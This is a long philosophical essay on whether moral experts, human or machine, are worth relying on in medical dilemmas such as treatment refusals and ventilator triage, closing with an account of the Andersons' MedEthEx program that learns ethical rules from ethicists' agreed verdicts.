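# Expertise and moral choice: relying on a person or a machine when a dilemma has no clear right answer

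## Relying on another's moral judgement when there may be no right answer

People often let someone else settle a moral question for them. A family leaves a decision about a dying parent to the doctor, the doctor takes it to an ethics committee, and some hospitals have plans that rely heavily on a scoring rule. The usual defence is that, as experts, the doctor and the committee know more, have seen more such cases, and so are more likely to be right. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether anyone is an expert in morals. Even if some people are, certain dilemmas may have no right answer, and it is not obvious what an expert could be better at in those cases.

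### Two cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, trained a program on versions of a medical dilemma where ethicists agree on the answer. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try once more to change the patient's mind. The right choice, they hold, depends on the details of the case. One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The health worker should accept this decision because it is fully autonomous. The patient understands his situation, and his choice is not driven by outside pressure or by an inner disturbance such as pain or irrational fear. Another patient refuses safe and simple surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face. He has resigned himself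 to being an outcast, and his doctor suspects depression, so she should try again. She should do the same with a man who has incurable cancer but has persuaded himself that he is free of it, and so declines chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. But if a patient refuses a drug because he believes a false rumour about it, and the drug would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, she should accept the refusal because so little is at stake.

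*Refusals and requests in defense of consistency* opens with a devout Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, knowing she will die without it. Most physicians think her doctor must respect her refusal, and the law in many places requires it. The doctor may not impose the transfusion, but how hard to try to persuade her remains an open question. Pressing a patient with settled convictions fails to respect her autonomy, while giving up too soon may leave a frightened or misinformed patient to a harm that a second conversation would have prevented.

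In the other case, two patients need the only free ventilator, both will die without it, and neither has the better claim. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes New York State's 2015 guidelines for a similar situation. Hospitals estimate each patient's risk of death from a score of organ failure (the SOFA score) and favour those whom a ventilator is most likely to save. If no clinical evidence separates two adults, the hospital draws lots. The state's task force rejected first come, first served because it penalises people who lack reliable transport and people who put off going to hospital out of distrust. By contrast, an Israeli national commission's protocol, set out in *Israeli Position Paper* (Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues, 2020), gives a health worker priority over another patient with equal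 medical prospects and, if a tie remains, gives the ventilator to whoever came first.

Whether two patients have equal claims depends on what counts as a claim, and planners disagree about that too. *Simulating crisis triage* reports that the University of California's 2020 rules give pregnant patients and critical care workers higher priority by subtracting points from their scores. New York gives health workers no priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same group of critically ill patients and found that one put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority class and the other 8.9%, and that the two selected substantially different people. The ventilator case therefore needs the stipulation that the patients are equal in every respect that ought to matter, whatever those respects are. With that stipulation,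 it is a natural candidate for a dilemma without a right answer. The treatment refusal is a less natural candidate, because at least some versions of it have answers that few ethicists would contest.

### Delegates, advisers and deference

A *moral delegate* is a person or machine that makes a moral choice on someone else's behalf. New York's planners created such a role. The doctor at the bedside examines the patient and sends the data to a triage officer or committee, who decides about the ventilator without ever meeting the patient.

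A *moral adviser* gives a moral verdict but leaves the choice to the person who asked. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present an algorithm that advises health-care staff in this way on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. Anderson and colleagues also chose to build an adviser before anything more independent, partly because ethicists do not agree about every dilemma and an adviser can leave the hard ones to its user. Doctors often advise in this sense. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses a patient named Thirumalesh who did not believe her doctors when they told her that her illness was in its final stage. In hindsight the doctors were clearly correct, but she still had the right to choose among the available treatments. The post compares a good doctor to a guide who offers directions.

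*Moral deference* is accepting a moral conclusion because someone else holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Deference concerns what a person comes to believe, whereas delegation concerns who makes the choice, and either can occur without the other. A doctor who hands the ventilator decision to the triage committee, as the rules require, but is convinced that the committee chose wrongly has delegated without deferring. A nurse who asks a colleague whether to raise the refused treatment again, is told "no", and comes to believe that it would be wrong without understanding why has deferred, though the choice remained hers. In practice, the roles of adviser and delegate can blur, as when a tired doctor follows a program's advice every time and so effectively lets it make the choice.

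### Where later events show who was right

Relying on experts is easy to defend in radiology. Suppose that two radiologists read the same hundred chest scans and disagree about twenty of them. Biopsies, operations and later scans reveal which shadows were tumours, and the hospital can count how often each radiologist was right. These results are incomplete, since patients whose scans look clean seldom have a biopsy, but they do not depend on what the radiologists think. A patient who cannot read a scan therefore has good reason to believe the radiologist with the better record.

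Only part of a triage decision can be checked against what happens later. Whether a patient with a given SOFA score will survive is a medical question that can be checked in this way. Steinberg and colleagues report that when researchers looked back at earlier epidemics, most of the patients who would have been denied intensive care because of their score had survived, which was one of the commission's reasons for using other measures. Follow-up can't settle the choice between two patients with equal claims. If the first patient gets the ventilator and recovers while the second dies, the hospital learns that the ventilator worked for the first patient, but not that he should have had it.

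Without an answer key, researchers may still be able to test moral judgement in part, by checking whether people's choices fit the principles they profess. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* reports that both groups' choices often conflicted with their own stated preferences, which is a reason for some modesty about clinical judgement. But consistency is a much weaker test of a moral choice than a biopsy is of a diagnosis. A clinician could be wrong every time while consistently following one of the policies in that study, which gives the ventilator to the oldest patient.

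### Unknown, disputed and absent answers

A question can have a right answer even if there is no way to check it. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody will ever find out which. A *determinate right answer* to a moral question is likewise correct whether or not anyone knows it. The term helps distinguish three situations that people easily confuse.

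Sometimes nobody knows the answer. The doctor whose patient refuses facial surgery may be unable to tell whether the refusal comes from depression or a settled preference. If she knew, she might find it easy to decide what to do. She lacks a fact about the patient, but a moral answer could also be unknown when all the facts are known, because nobody has yet worked out what follows from them.

The Israeli commission's 26 members, drawn from medicine, philosophy, law, religion and other fields, agreed unanimously on practical criteria for admitting patients to intensive care and putting them on ventilators. They divided roughly equally over whether doctors may take a patient with slim chances off a ventilator, and set the question aside (Israeli law appeared to forbid it in any case). One half may still have been right, but the split may affect what the members can claim to know. According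 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), some philosophers hold that anyone who learns that an equally well-equipped thinker disagrees should drop the contested belief or at least hold it less confidently. If they are right, members on both sides may have lost whatever knowledge they had of the answer, or never had any, but the question could still have a right answer.

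A moral question may sometimes have no right answer, because the options tie, because nobody can compare them, or because the question's moral terms are vague. Even moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can grant that some contested issues lack an objectively correct answer while insisting that others have one. Critics reply that this concession does little to explain the fiercest disputes, because competent people would probably notice if a question had no answer and stop forming confident views about it, yet people in these disputes remain confident. If the critics are right, heated disagreement is a poor sign that a question has no answer. The ventilator case seems a more promising example of such a question, because few people would insist that the first of two equal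 patients must have the machine.

There may be no right answer about which of two patients should get a ventilator, but there is still a good answer about how the hospital should choose between them. The New York task force gave reasons for preferring a lottery to a queue, and those reasons could be sound or unsound even if neither patient has a stronger claim.

### The expertise argument

These distinctions make it possible to state the worry exactly. The expertise argument runs as follows.

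(1) Expertise justifies relying on a delegate's verdict only if the delegate is more likely to be right.

(2) Nobody can be right about a question that has no determinate right answer.

(3) Some moral dilemmas have no determinate right answer.

(4) So expertise cannot justify relying on a delegate's verdict in those dilemmas.

The comparison in (1) is between the delegate and the person who would otherwise have decided. If *d* is the chance that the delegate's verdict is correct and *s* is the chance that the person's own verdict would be, expertise supports reliance only when *d* is greater than *s*. In a dilemma without a right answer, both are zero, so the delegate has no advantage, however expert they are. The same reasoning applies to an adviser if the person who asked simply defers to the adviser's verdict.

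The argument has less force when someone merely suspects that there is no right answer. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the question raised by her patient's refusal has a right answer. If it has one, an ethics committee would find it 80% of the time and she would find it 60% of the time. The committee then has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and she has a 30% chance, so on her evidence she should still rely on the committee. The argument's conclusion matters in practice when the person deciding whether to rely on another has good reason to think there is no right answer, as in the case of the two equal patients.

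*Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) discusses an older, better-known and more sweeping argument, which it calls the argument from the absence of objectivity. This argument holds that there are no moral experts, because expertise requires objective knowledge and ethics contains none. Rodríguez-López and Rueda object that it begs the question against moral realists, who reject its premise about ethics. The expertise argument avoids that objection, because a realist can accept all three of its premises. It allows for experts on most moral questions and denies them a role only where there is no right answer.

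### Possible replies

One reply is to reject premise (1) and hold that expertise is something other than being right. Rodríguez-López and Rueda point to economics and genetic counselling, where people look to experts for well-reasoned answers that rest partly on value judgements. They also point to criticism of literature, music and film, where there may be standards for ranking judgements even if the judgements are subjective. They add that some philosophers take moral expertise to be the ability to justify one's judgements coherently, whether or not those judgements state objective facts.

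Premise (3) can also be challenged. Perhaps every dilemma has an answer, and some seem to lack one only because moral theory is unfinished. Anderson and colleagues lean this way when they list completeness among the marks of a good ethical theory, meaning that it should tell us how to act in any dilemma we might face.

Someone could also accept the premises and point out that the conclusion rules out little, because expertise can narrow the options even where it cannot select one. New York's planners excluded race, ability to pay and standing in the community from triage decisions, and they may well have been right. An expert who knows which considerations to exclude is useful even if she has nothing to add once two equal patients remain.

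Finally, there may be reasons to delegate that are unrelated to expertise. Han and Koch explain that the New York guidelines use a separate triage officer to keep caring for a patient apart from rationing ventilators. Steinberg and colleagues hope that common rules will relieve medical staff of some of the emotional burden of choosing. Neither purpose requires a triage officer who is more likely than the bedside doctor to pick the right patient.

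## What a moral expert is supposed to be good at

Premise (1) of the expertise argument assumes that an expert is worth relying on because she is more likely to be right. That is true of a kidney specialist. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, ask why a doctor who readily calls a kidney specialist should not also call an ethicist about the moral side of a treatment plan. The Joint Commission, an independent body, accredits American hospitals only if they have some way of handling ethical concerns. Most hospitals have an ethics committee, and some also run a consultation service. But people in the field disagree about whether the ethicist should recommend a course of action or only clarify which values conflict.

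Philosophers are divided too. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries, a large majority of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost 40% credited philosophers with superior analytical skills in moral matters, and almost 50% credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. The respondents were rating their own profession, so the survey is poor evidence that philosophers have either advantage. But it does show that people who believe in moral experts may have different abilities in mind. Of these two abilities, only better knowledge of what is right fits premise (1) directly.

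### Four jobs at the bedside

Suppose an ethicist advises a doctor whose patient refuses treatment. She might identify the relevant features of the case, such as whether the patient understands his illness and how much harm the refusal would do. She might rule out some options, such as sedating him and treating him anyway. She might check whether the doctor's judgements are consistent by asking why he wants to contest this refusal when he accepted a very similar one last week. Finally, she might choose an option and tell the doctor to accept the refusal or to try again.

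An ethicist can select an option on its merits only if the doctor's question has a determinate right answer. Ruling options out requires only an answer to a narrower question, since forced treatment can be wrong even if there is no fact about whether the doctor should try persuasion once more. For the ethicist to find the relevant features, there must be truths about what matters, or she must share a view of what matters with the people she is helping. Checking consistency requires the least, because whether two judgements conflict is mostly a question of logic, and even someone who thinks morality is a matter of taste can want to avoid contradicting himself.

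In the ventilator case, the same ethicist could identify the relevant features, rule out bad options and check that the hospital handled last month's tie the same way, but she would have no grounds for choosing between two equal patients.

### Singer's case for moral philosophers

In the middle of the twentieth century, several prominent philosophers denied that their subject equipped them to give moral advice. Watson and Guidry-Grimes recall that A. J. Ayer thought it a mistake to look to philosophers for moral guidance, and that C. D. Broad said philosophers had no special information about ethics. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, in *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (2014), quote his central claim that it would be surprising if moral philosophers were not generally better placed than other people to reach "right, or soundly based" moral conclusions.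 He argued that their training helps them understand moral concepts and the logic of moral arguments, and that their job lets them think about moral issues all day.

Bina and colleagues turn Singer's view into three conditions for moral expertise. The expert must understand moral concepts and know the main ethical theories. She must be able to construct good moral arguments and spot fallacies. She must also have the relevant information about the question she is asked. A philosopher, like anyone else, fails this last condition on questions about intensive care until she has studied it.

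An expert of this kind could be useful when a patient refuses treatment. She might notice that the doctor has judged the patient incompetent merely because he disagrees. She could also read about how depression affects people's decisions, which the doctor may have no time to do. She could do similar work on a hospital's rules for allocating ventilators. But if two patients have equal claims, more thinking would not help her choose between them.

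In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) objects to Singer's emphasis on time. If two people start from the same premises and reach the same conclusion, the slower one is no more expert, and a good cook works faster than a beginner. Mintz-Woo thinks Singer confused expertise with something that often helps people acquire it. This seems right, but it doesn't undermine most of Singer's practical case. A tired doctor has some reason to trust a person who has thought about refusals for years, even if a quicker thinker could have reached the same view in an afternoon.

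The phrase "right, or soundly based" raises a more serious difficulty. A judgment can be soundly based without being right, because a person can reason carefully from good evidence to a false conclusion. Premise (1) is about being right, and a defender of moral expertise has to decide whether to claim that much.

### Being right more often

A strong moral expert holds true moral beliefs more reliably than most people do. Mintz-Woo defines a strong expert as someone who knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position and can validly infer important conclusions from it and the relevant facts. Such an expert's arguments are therefore sound, meaning that they are valid and have true premises.

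Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral philosophers are more reliable than the average person. He starts from most people's belief that they are more likely to answer a moral question correctly after working through it. Someone who is unsure whether to become a vegetarian, or how much to give to charity, usually puts off the decision to gather facts, look for biases, compare similar cases and talk to people whose judgement she respects. This preparation would be pointless if she didn't expect her future self to be more likely to get the answer right.

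Lohmar then imagines giving an ordinary person a moral philosopher's advantages one at a time. This person is wondering how much to give to charity, and she already knows as much as any philosopher about what charities do and how effective they are. First she gets many more hours to think. Then she gains access to what others have written on the question and the skill to assess it. Last, she presents her view to people with the same advantages and revises it in response to their objections. Lohmar thinks each change should make her significantly more reliable, and since she ends up with exactly the traits of a moral philosopher, moral philosophers should also be more reliable than ordinary people.

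This argument has some force, but it works only if reflection brings people closer to the truth and doesn't just make them better at defending what they already thought. Lohmar replies that people can often name the mistakes they have corrected, such as a consideration they missed or a fact they got wrong. He also points out that reflection often leaves them less confident, because they see how complicated the question is.

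Lohmar recognises that being better than average is not quite enough for expertise. Suppose that the average person answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 30% of the time and a better judge does so 45% of the time. In the notation of the first section, *d* is greater than *s*, but anyone who knew these figures should do the opposite of what the better judge advises and be right 55% of the time. Lohmar therefore thinks that experts must also be clearly better than chance. He suggests that ordinary people already do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, in which case anyone much more reliable would probably qualify. He compares philosophers with economists and psychologists, and doesn't claim that philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers.

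In the treatment refusal, a strong expert would tell the doctor whether to accept the patient's decision, and she would usually be right. In the ventilator case, she might correctly believe that the two patients have equal claims when a colleague wrongly thinks that the more polite one deserves the machine. But that belief gives her no reason to choose one patient over the other. Premise (1) fits this account almost by definition, because greater reliability is all a strong expert offers.

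### Seeing what follows

A weak moral expert is good at seeing what is morally relevant and what follows from moral premises, but does not claim to reach truer conclusions than other people. Mintz-Woo's weak expert knows a range of moral positions that philosophers currently take seriously and can work out what each implies. Her arguments are valid, but she may not know whether their premises are true. Mintz-Woo uses "valid" broadly, to include good reasoning from evidence as well as strict deduction.

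When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion, a weak expert could show her doctor that if competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies, she may refuse even though she will die. A doctor who wants to override her must give up that principle or find an exception to it. The expert could also show a doctor who cares only about patients' welfare that his view seems to permit transfusing her by force. Mintz-Woo says that a clinical ethicist should be familiar with many moral positions because she will meet patients with many values and should be able to work with those values, within reasonable limits.

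Schaefer and Savulescu, as described by Bina and colleagues, list six capacities that make someone a reliable moral judge: logical competence, understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to revising one's opinions, empathy, and avoidance of bias. To illustrate logical competence, they imagine someone who believes that every corrupt politician should be punished, however mild the corruption. He admits that his favourite politician is mildly corrupt, but thinks she should go free because of her good work. He has to give up one of these beliefs, though he can't work out which by logic alone.

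Bina and colleagues argue that the superiority of such experts must lie in a kind of understanding that does not require truth. A person can grasp how the parts of a moral theory fit together, and explain what it implies for a new case, even if the theory is false. This makes the account easier to defend against people who doubt that there are moral truths. The price, they say, is that moral experts turn out to have a narrower role than experts elsewhere. A visitor to Thailand can simply go where a local guide says the snorkelling is best, whereas a moral expert of this kind mainly supplies reasons that others must assess for themselves. (Whether people should ever accept a moral conclusion on someone's word is a further dispute.)

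The possibility of weak moral expertise does not refute premise (1), because the premise is about relying on an expert's verdict. People can have good reason to consult a weak expert for other help, even if she is no more likely than they are to reach true moral conclusions. She is more likely than the doctor to be right about what a principle implies or whether two judgements conflict, and those questions usually have determinate answers. The doctor can rely on her to answer them without relying on her to make the decision.

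When people have to weigh very different values, it is somewhat plausible that a verdict with better reasons behind it is preferable even if no verdict is correct. This is not true in the ventilator case, because the patients' claims are equal and any argument that one of them has the better claim must contain a mistake. A careful reasoner would refuse to rank the patients and would ask how to choose between them fairly. She could then explain that someone who thinks each patient should have an equal chance has a reason to draw lots.

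### Doing the right thing without a theory

Some philosophers think moral expertise is more like skiing than scholarship, a view Bina and colleagues call the skilled agent account. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a child begins with a simple rule such as "never lie" and learns to make exceptions when the truth would seriously hurt someone. With enough practice, she usually sees what to do without consulting a rule, though she still needs to deliberate in unfamiliar situations.

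Bina and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's example of Julie, a kind and honest woman who reliably does the right thing because she notices the morally important features of a situation. If someone asks her to explain, she may only shrug and say that it was the right thing to do. An experienced nurse may have similar skills that a textbook on autonomy wouldn't teach her. She might sense that a patient who says he has made up his mind is really frightened, and know how to raise the treatment again without making him feel cornered.

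The nurse can show this skill only if some responses to the patient are better than others. Bina and colleagues think this creates a problem when people disagree about which responses are better. Someone who follows her society's moral code perfectly may strike the next generation as cruel or prejudiced, and if she can't explain herself, critics can't argue with her. Singer made a related point in 1972, when he wrote that a good person could live without reflection only if society's moral code were perfect and undisputed.

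Practical skill would still help in the ventilator case, even though there is no right patient to choose. A skilled doctor can tell both families the truth, treat them with the same care, and keep the patient who doesn't get the ventilator comfortable. If the doctor had a strong feeling that one of the two should get it, there would be no reason to trust that feeling, because when the claims are equal, it must be a response to something that shouldn't count.

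Julia Annas and others have proposed a hybrid account, on which an expert must be able to act well and explain why her actions are right. Bina and colleagues reply that this is too demanding, because very few people would have the virtue, the knowledge of what is objectively good and the intellectual skill it requires.

### More than one kind of expert

Bina and colleagues conclude that there is no single ability every moral expert must have. They define experts by what they do for other people. Some analyse difficult cases and help people reach informed decisions, while others set an example of how to behave in ordinary life. A person may do one of these things well and the other badly. A hospital can therefore have good reason to consult an ethicist with an unpleasant character about its policy on refusals, and to let new doctors learn bedside manner from a nurse who has never studied moral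 philosophy.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a case that shows why a hospital may need both. A 45-year-old man has refused amputation of his gangrenous leg, although the operation would probably extend his life. As the infection worsens, it becomes unclear whether he can still make his own decisions. His wife begs the surgeon to operate and says he really wants to live, but his son says he would rather die than be disabled. The nurses are increasingly uneasy about letting him die, and the surgeon can't reach her senior colleague. This is harder than the refusals in the first section, where the patient was competent. A philosopher in a seminar could stipulate what the man really wants and discuss the principle, but someone helping at the bedside has to work out how much weight to give each relative's account while he gets worse.

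Watson and Guidry-Grimes use the term *practical moral expertise* for the ability to help others make better decisions in such conditions. They distinguish it from academic knowledge of ethics and from the ability to live well oneself, though they think it probably requires some of each. They accept that it may be rare, or even impossible.

The pluralist view explains why people who discuss moral experts so often seem to talk past one another. It doesn't require moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks, and Bina and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether such truths exist. They also suggest that experts in analysis might "perhaps" serve as decision-makers in complex cases, but the pluralist needs to say more to support that. An ethicist can be excellent at explaining a ventilator policy but no better than the doctor at choosing between two equal patients, so being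 an expert of some kind doesn't make her a good moral delegate for every decision.

### The objection from common-sense morality

In 2011, David Archard objected to the idea that moral philosophers are experts in morality. In Priaulx and colleagues' account, he understands expertise as a command of knowledge that other people lack. He argues that moral philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic moral maxims that ordinary people know and use every day, so they can't claim to command moral knowledge that others don't have.

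Christopher Cowley similarly argues that educated people who have never studied philosophy are familiar with the main arguments for and against euthanasia. In his view, a philosopher who decides that one consideration outweighs another is relying on an intuition, like everybody else.

Priaulx and colleagues reply that Archard conflates being an expert with having exclusive authority. They draw on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who link expertise to tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in an activity and can't fully write down. Almost everyone in Britain speaks English expertly, though nobody would call them specialists for it. Priaulx and colleagues think ordinary moral judgement is a similarly widespread expertise. Some people judge better than others, and some also have specialist skills. Members of an ethics committee learn to apply general principles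 to its cases, whether or not they are philosophers. A philosopher can also use her training to spot inconsistencies for the committee.

They also point out that Archard leaves philosophers a substantial role. He thinks philosophers should advise and "coach" other people to see why one judgement is better than another. A coach who can do this seems to have some expertise.

This reply works well for the weaker forms of expertise. It is common sense that patients' wishes and welfare both matter, but seeing what each implies for an unusual refusal may take practice. Archard's objection is harder to answer when a philosopher claims authority to choose the final option, because that often means giving some of these shared considerations more weight than other people do. Watson and Guidry-Grimes also find the reply incomplete, because Priaulx and colleagues do not say whether the good judgement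 they describe is only skill in making one's own decisions or includes helping other people with theirs.

### How would anyone know?

Michael Cholbi set out the *credentials problem* for moral expertise in 2007. As Mintz-Woo explains it, even if one group of people held true moral beliefs more often than the rest, no one would have a generally reliable way to identify that group. People usually recognise experts by their track record, qualifications, reputation and standing among other experts. Bina and colleagues note that these signs are useful only if people broadly agree on how to measure success, which they often don't in ethics.

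The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath describes a version of the problem of identifying moral experts in *Sarah McGrath*, a bioethics podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert. Someone who knows no meteorology can still find out which weather app is more reliable by going outside. He can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes last, and directions by whether he arrives. But when Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, disagree about a moral question, he seems to have only his own moral judgement to test them with, and that is not an independent check.

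Pierson argues that people with poor moral judgement tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still identify a good navigator. The people best able to recognise a moral expert may therefore be the ones who need one least. McGrath agrees that this is a deep problem, but she thinks morality differs from other fields only in degree, because people have some evidence about who is reliable.

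McGrath proposes past disagreements as one kind of evidence. If a woman has often argued with a friend about moral questions and has usually come to agree with the friend after further thought, she has some reason to suspect that the friend is right where they still disagree. This evidence is useful but imperfect, since the friend might just be unusually persuasive. McGrath also suggests that unrest may be a sign of an unjust society, and that people would find experts easier to identify if moral theorists all came to agree, which they have not yet done.

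The podcast's hosts ask whether history can help. Utilitarians often point out that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. McGrath accepts that a good record of this kind would count in favour of utilitarianism, but says a fair test must compare it with the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. The test also relies on present-day moral beliefs to decide who was ahead, so it helps only to the extent that those beliefs are correct.

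Rodríguez-López and Rueda are more optimistic. They argue that nobody is a complete novice in morality and that people can recognise a good argument without being able to produce one. They add that people can check how often an adviser has answered moral questions correctly and whether those who took the advice are living better lives. The point about recognising good arguments is stronger than the one about track records. A doctor can follow an ethicist's explanation of why two refusals differ and judge for herself whether it makes sense. But she can't count an adviser's correct answers without knowing what they are, and deciding whose moral life has improved is itself a moral judgement.

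The credentials problem is therefore worst for strong moral expertise. Outsiders can test at least some of a weak expert's work, because they can ask another trained person to check an argument without first agreeing whether its conclusion is true. Outsiders also need to know whether an adviser is honest. Julia Driver, whom Watson and Guidry-Grimes quote, remarks that Satan might have superior moral knowledge but it would still be unwise to follow his advice. Cholbi thinks that people would, other things being equal, distrust a moral expert who was unmoved by her own recommendations, though she could still be right.

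### Does the order of the cases matter?

Some tests for bias, like checks on consistency, can be done without knowing the right answer. If an ethicist reaches a different verdict merely because she read another case first, something irrelevant has influenced her. Psychologists call this an order effect. In a framing effect, the irrelevant influence is how the case is described. A person might approve of an operation when told that nine in ten patients survive it, but object when told that it kills one in ten.

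The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied such effects in experiments published in 2012 and 2015. They compared professional philosophers with people outside the subject to see whether training in philosophy makes moral judgements more stable. Bina and colleagues report that the philosophers were just as susceptible to these biases, both when they evaluated moral problems and when they had to apply moral principles coherently. Bina and colleagues consider this a compelling objection to the idea that philosophical training produces moral experts.

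The results count against Singer's expectation that training would make philosophers better at moral questions, but they do not refute strong moral expertise. If the questions have right answers and a fifth of philosophers' verdicts change with the order of the cases, each of those verdicts can be correct in at most one order. Philosophers would then be right at most 90% of the time on average. The same ceiling applies to non-philosophers if their verdicts are equally unstable, but the two groups could still differ greatly in how often they are right. Lohmar, discussing bias in general, argues that it would have to be peculiar to philosophers, and very strong, to cancel out the benefits of their extra knowledge and discussion. Still, evidence that training does not protect philosophers from an obvious source of error weakens their claim to be more reliable.

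Mintz-Woo defends weak moral expertise by suggesting that the biases affect philosophers' substantive judgements more than their ability to draw inferences. He cites Prinzing and Vazquez, who found in 2025 that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Their earlier review was inconclusive, partly because people who reason well may be more likely to choose philosophy. As Mintz-Woo says, that possibility matters little to someone who only wants to find good reasoners. But his defence is incomplete if philosophers are no better than other people at applying principles coherently, because a weak expert is also supposed to be good at keeping judgements consistent.

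The experiments provide less evidence about practical skill, since responding to a written case is quite different from calming a frightened patient. They give a pluralist reason to doubt one sort of expert, but little reason to doubt the sort with practical skill.

Order effects would be especially troubling if a hospital asked an expert to choose between two patients with equal claims, because she might favour the one whose file she read first. New York's planners rejected first come, first served as unfair. An expert with this bias could bring back something very like it without anyone noticing, whereas a lottery would avoid the bias.

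## Anderson and Anderson's machines that learn from ethicists' agreement

A program that applies one fixed rule should give the same verdict on a patient's case regardless of which cases it processed earlier, but the right rule is hard to find. Since the early 2000s Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried to extract such rules from the judgements of ethicists. They collect cases where ethicists agree about what to do, and a program searches for a principle that fits all of those verdicts. If ethicists are more likely than other people to be right about such cases, a machine that follows the principle may be too. Premise (1) of the expertise argument would then support relying on it.

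### From duties to numbers

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, applied a form of utilitarianism in which the right action produces the most pleasure overall. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect is. Jeremy multiplies each estimate by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the likelihood, and adds up the results for each action. If two actions have the same total, it displays both, because the theory counts them as equally right. The Andersons gave up the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five, but they kept scoring.

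Anderson and Anderson turned to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several moral duties and that none of them is absolute. He called these *prima facie duties*, meaning that each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons imagine someone who has promised to clean his elderly parents' gutters today. A friend rings to say that her car has broken down, and reminds him that he owes her a favour. He has a duty to keep his promise and a duty to return the favour, and Ross thought that only intuition could settle which is stronger. The Andersons find this unsatisfactory because people's intuitions differ and tend to favour whatever suits them, and because a machine has no intuitions to consult.

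For medicine, the Andersons used the four duties in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harming them, benefit them, and be just. Their program MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert) uses the first three to advise health workers about the treatment refusals described in the first section. It leaves out justice, the duty most relevant to sharing out ventilators, but the Andersons hoped to add it later and see how far bioethicists agreed about it.

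Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the fullest satisfaction. Suppose a patient understands his illness but refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would prevent some fairly mild complications. Accepting his decision scores 2 for autonomy, but −1 for harm and −1 for benefit, because he will be somewhat worse off. Trying again to persuade him scores −1 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other duties. The program uses only the differences between these scores, so accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy and behind by 2 on each of the other duties. Anderson and Anderson say that medical ethicists would accept this refusal.

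### Four training cases and fourteen others

Only 18 cases of this kind are possible on the Andersons' scales. A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and benefit at stake can each be great, moderate or absent, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 combinations. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them: the deadly infection, the false rumour, the denied cancer and the facial growth. They entered the scores and the correct action for each case. They then swapped the two actions in each to create four negative examples, in which the first action is not preferable to the second.

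MedEthEx learns by *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules. It starts from the most permissive rule possible, on which every action is preferable to every other. That rule fits the four positive examples but also, wrongly, the four negative ones. The program then raises the minimum differences that one action needs in order to beat another, and adds alternative clauses where it has to, until the rule fits all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. On the rule it learned, one action is preferable to another if any of these is true:

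- It is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on avoiding harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It is ahead by at least 3 on benefit, and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. She should therefore accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the other nine, she should challenge the six that involve harm and the one in which only a large benefit is at stake, and accept the remaining two. The Andersons report that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 cases they had not used for training.

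The program's score of fourteen out of fourteen is less impressive because twelve of the cases were easy. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should surely accept one with milder consequences, and eight of the cases follow from the deadly infection case in this way. Another four follow just as directly from the cases of the false rumour and the denied cancer. The program had to extrapolate only in the remaining two, where the refusal was not fully autonomous and risked harm, but no benefit was at stake.

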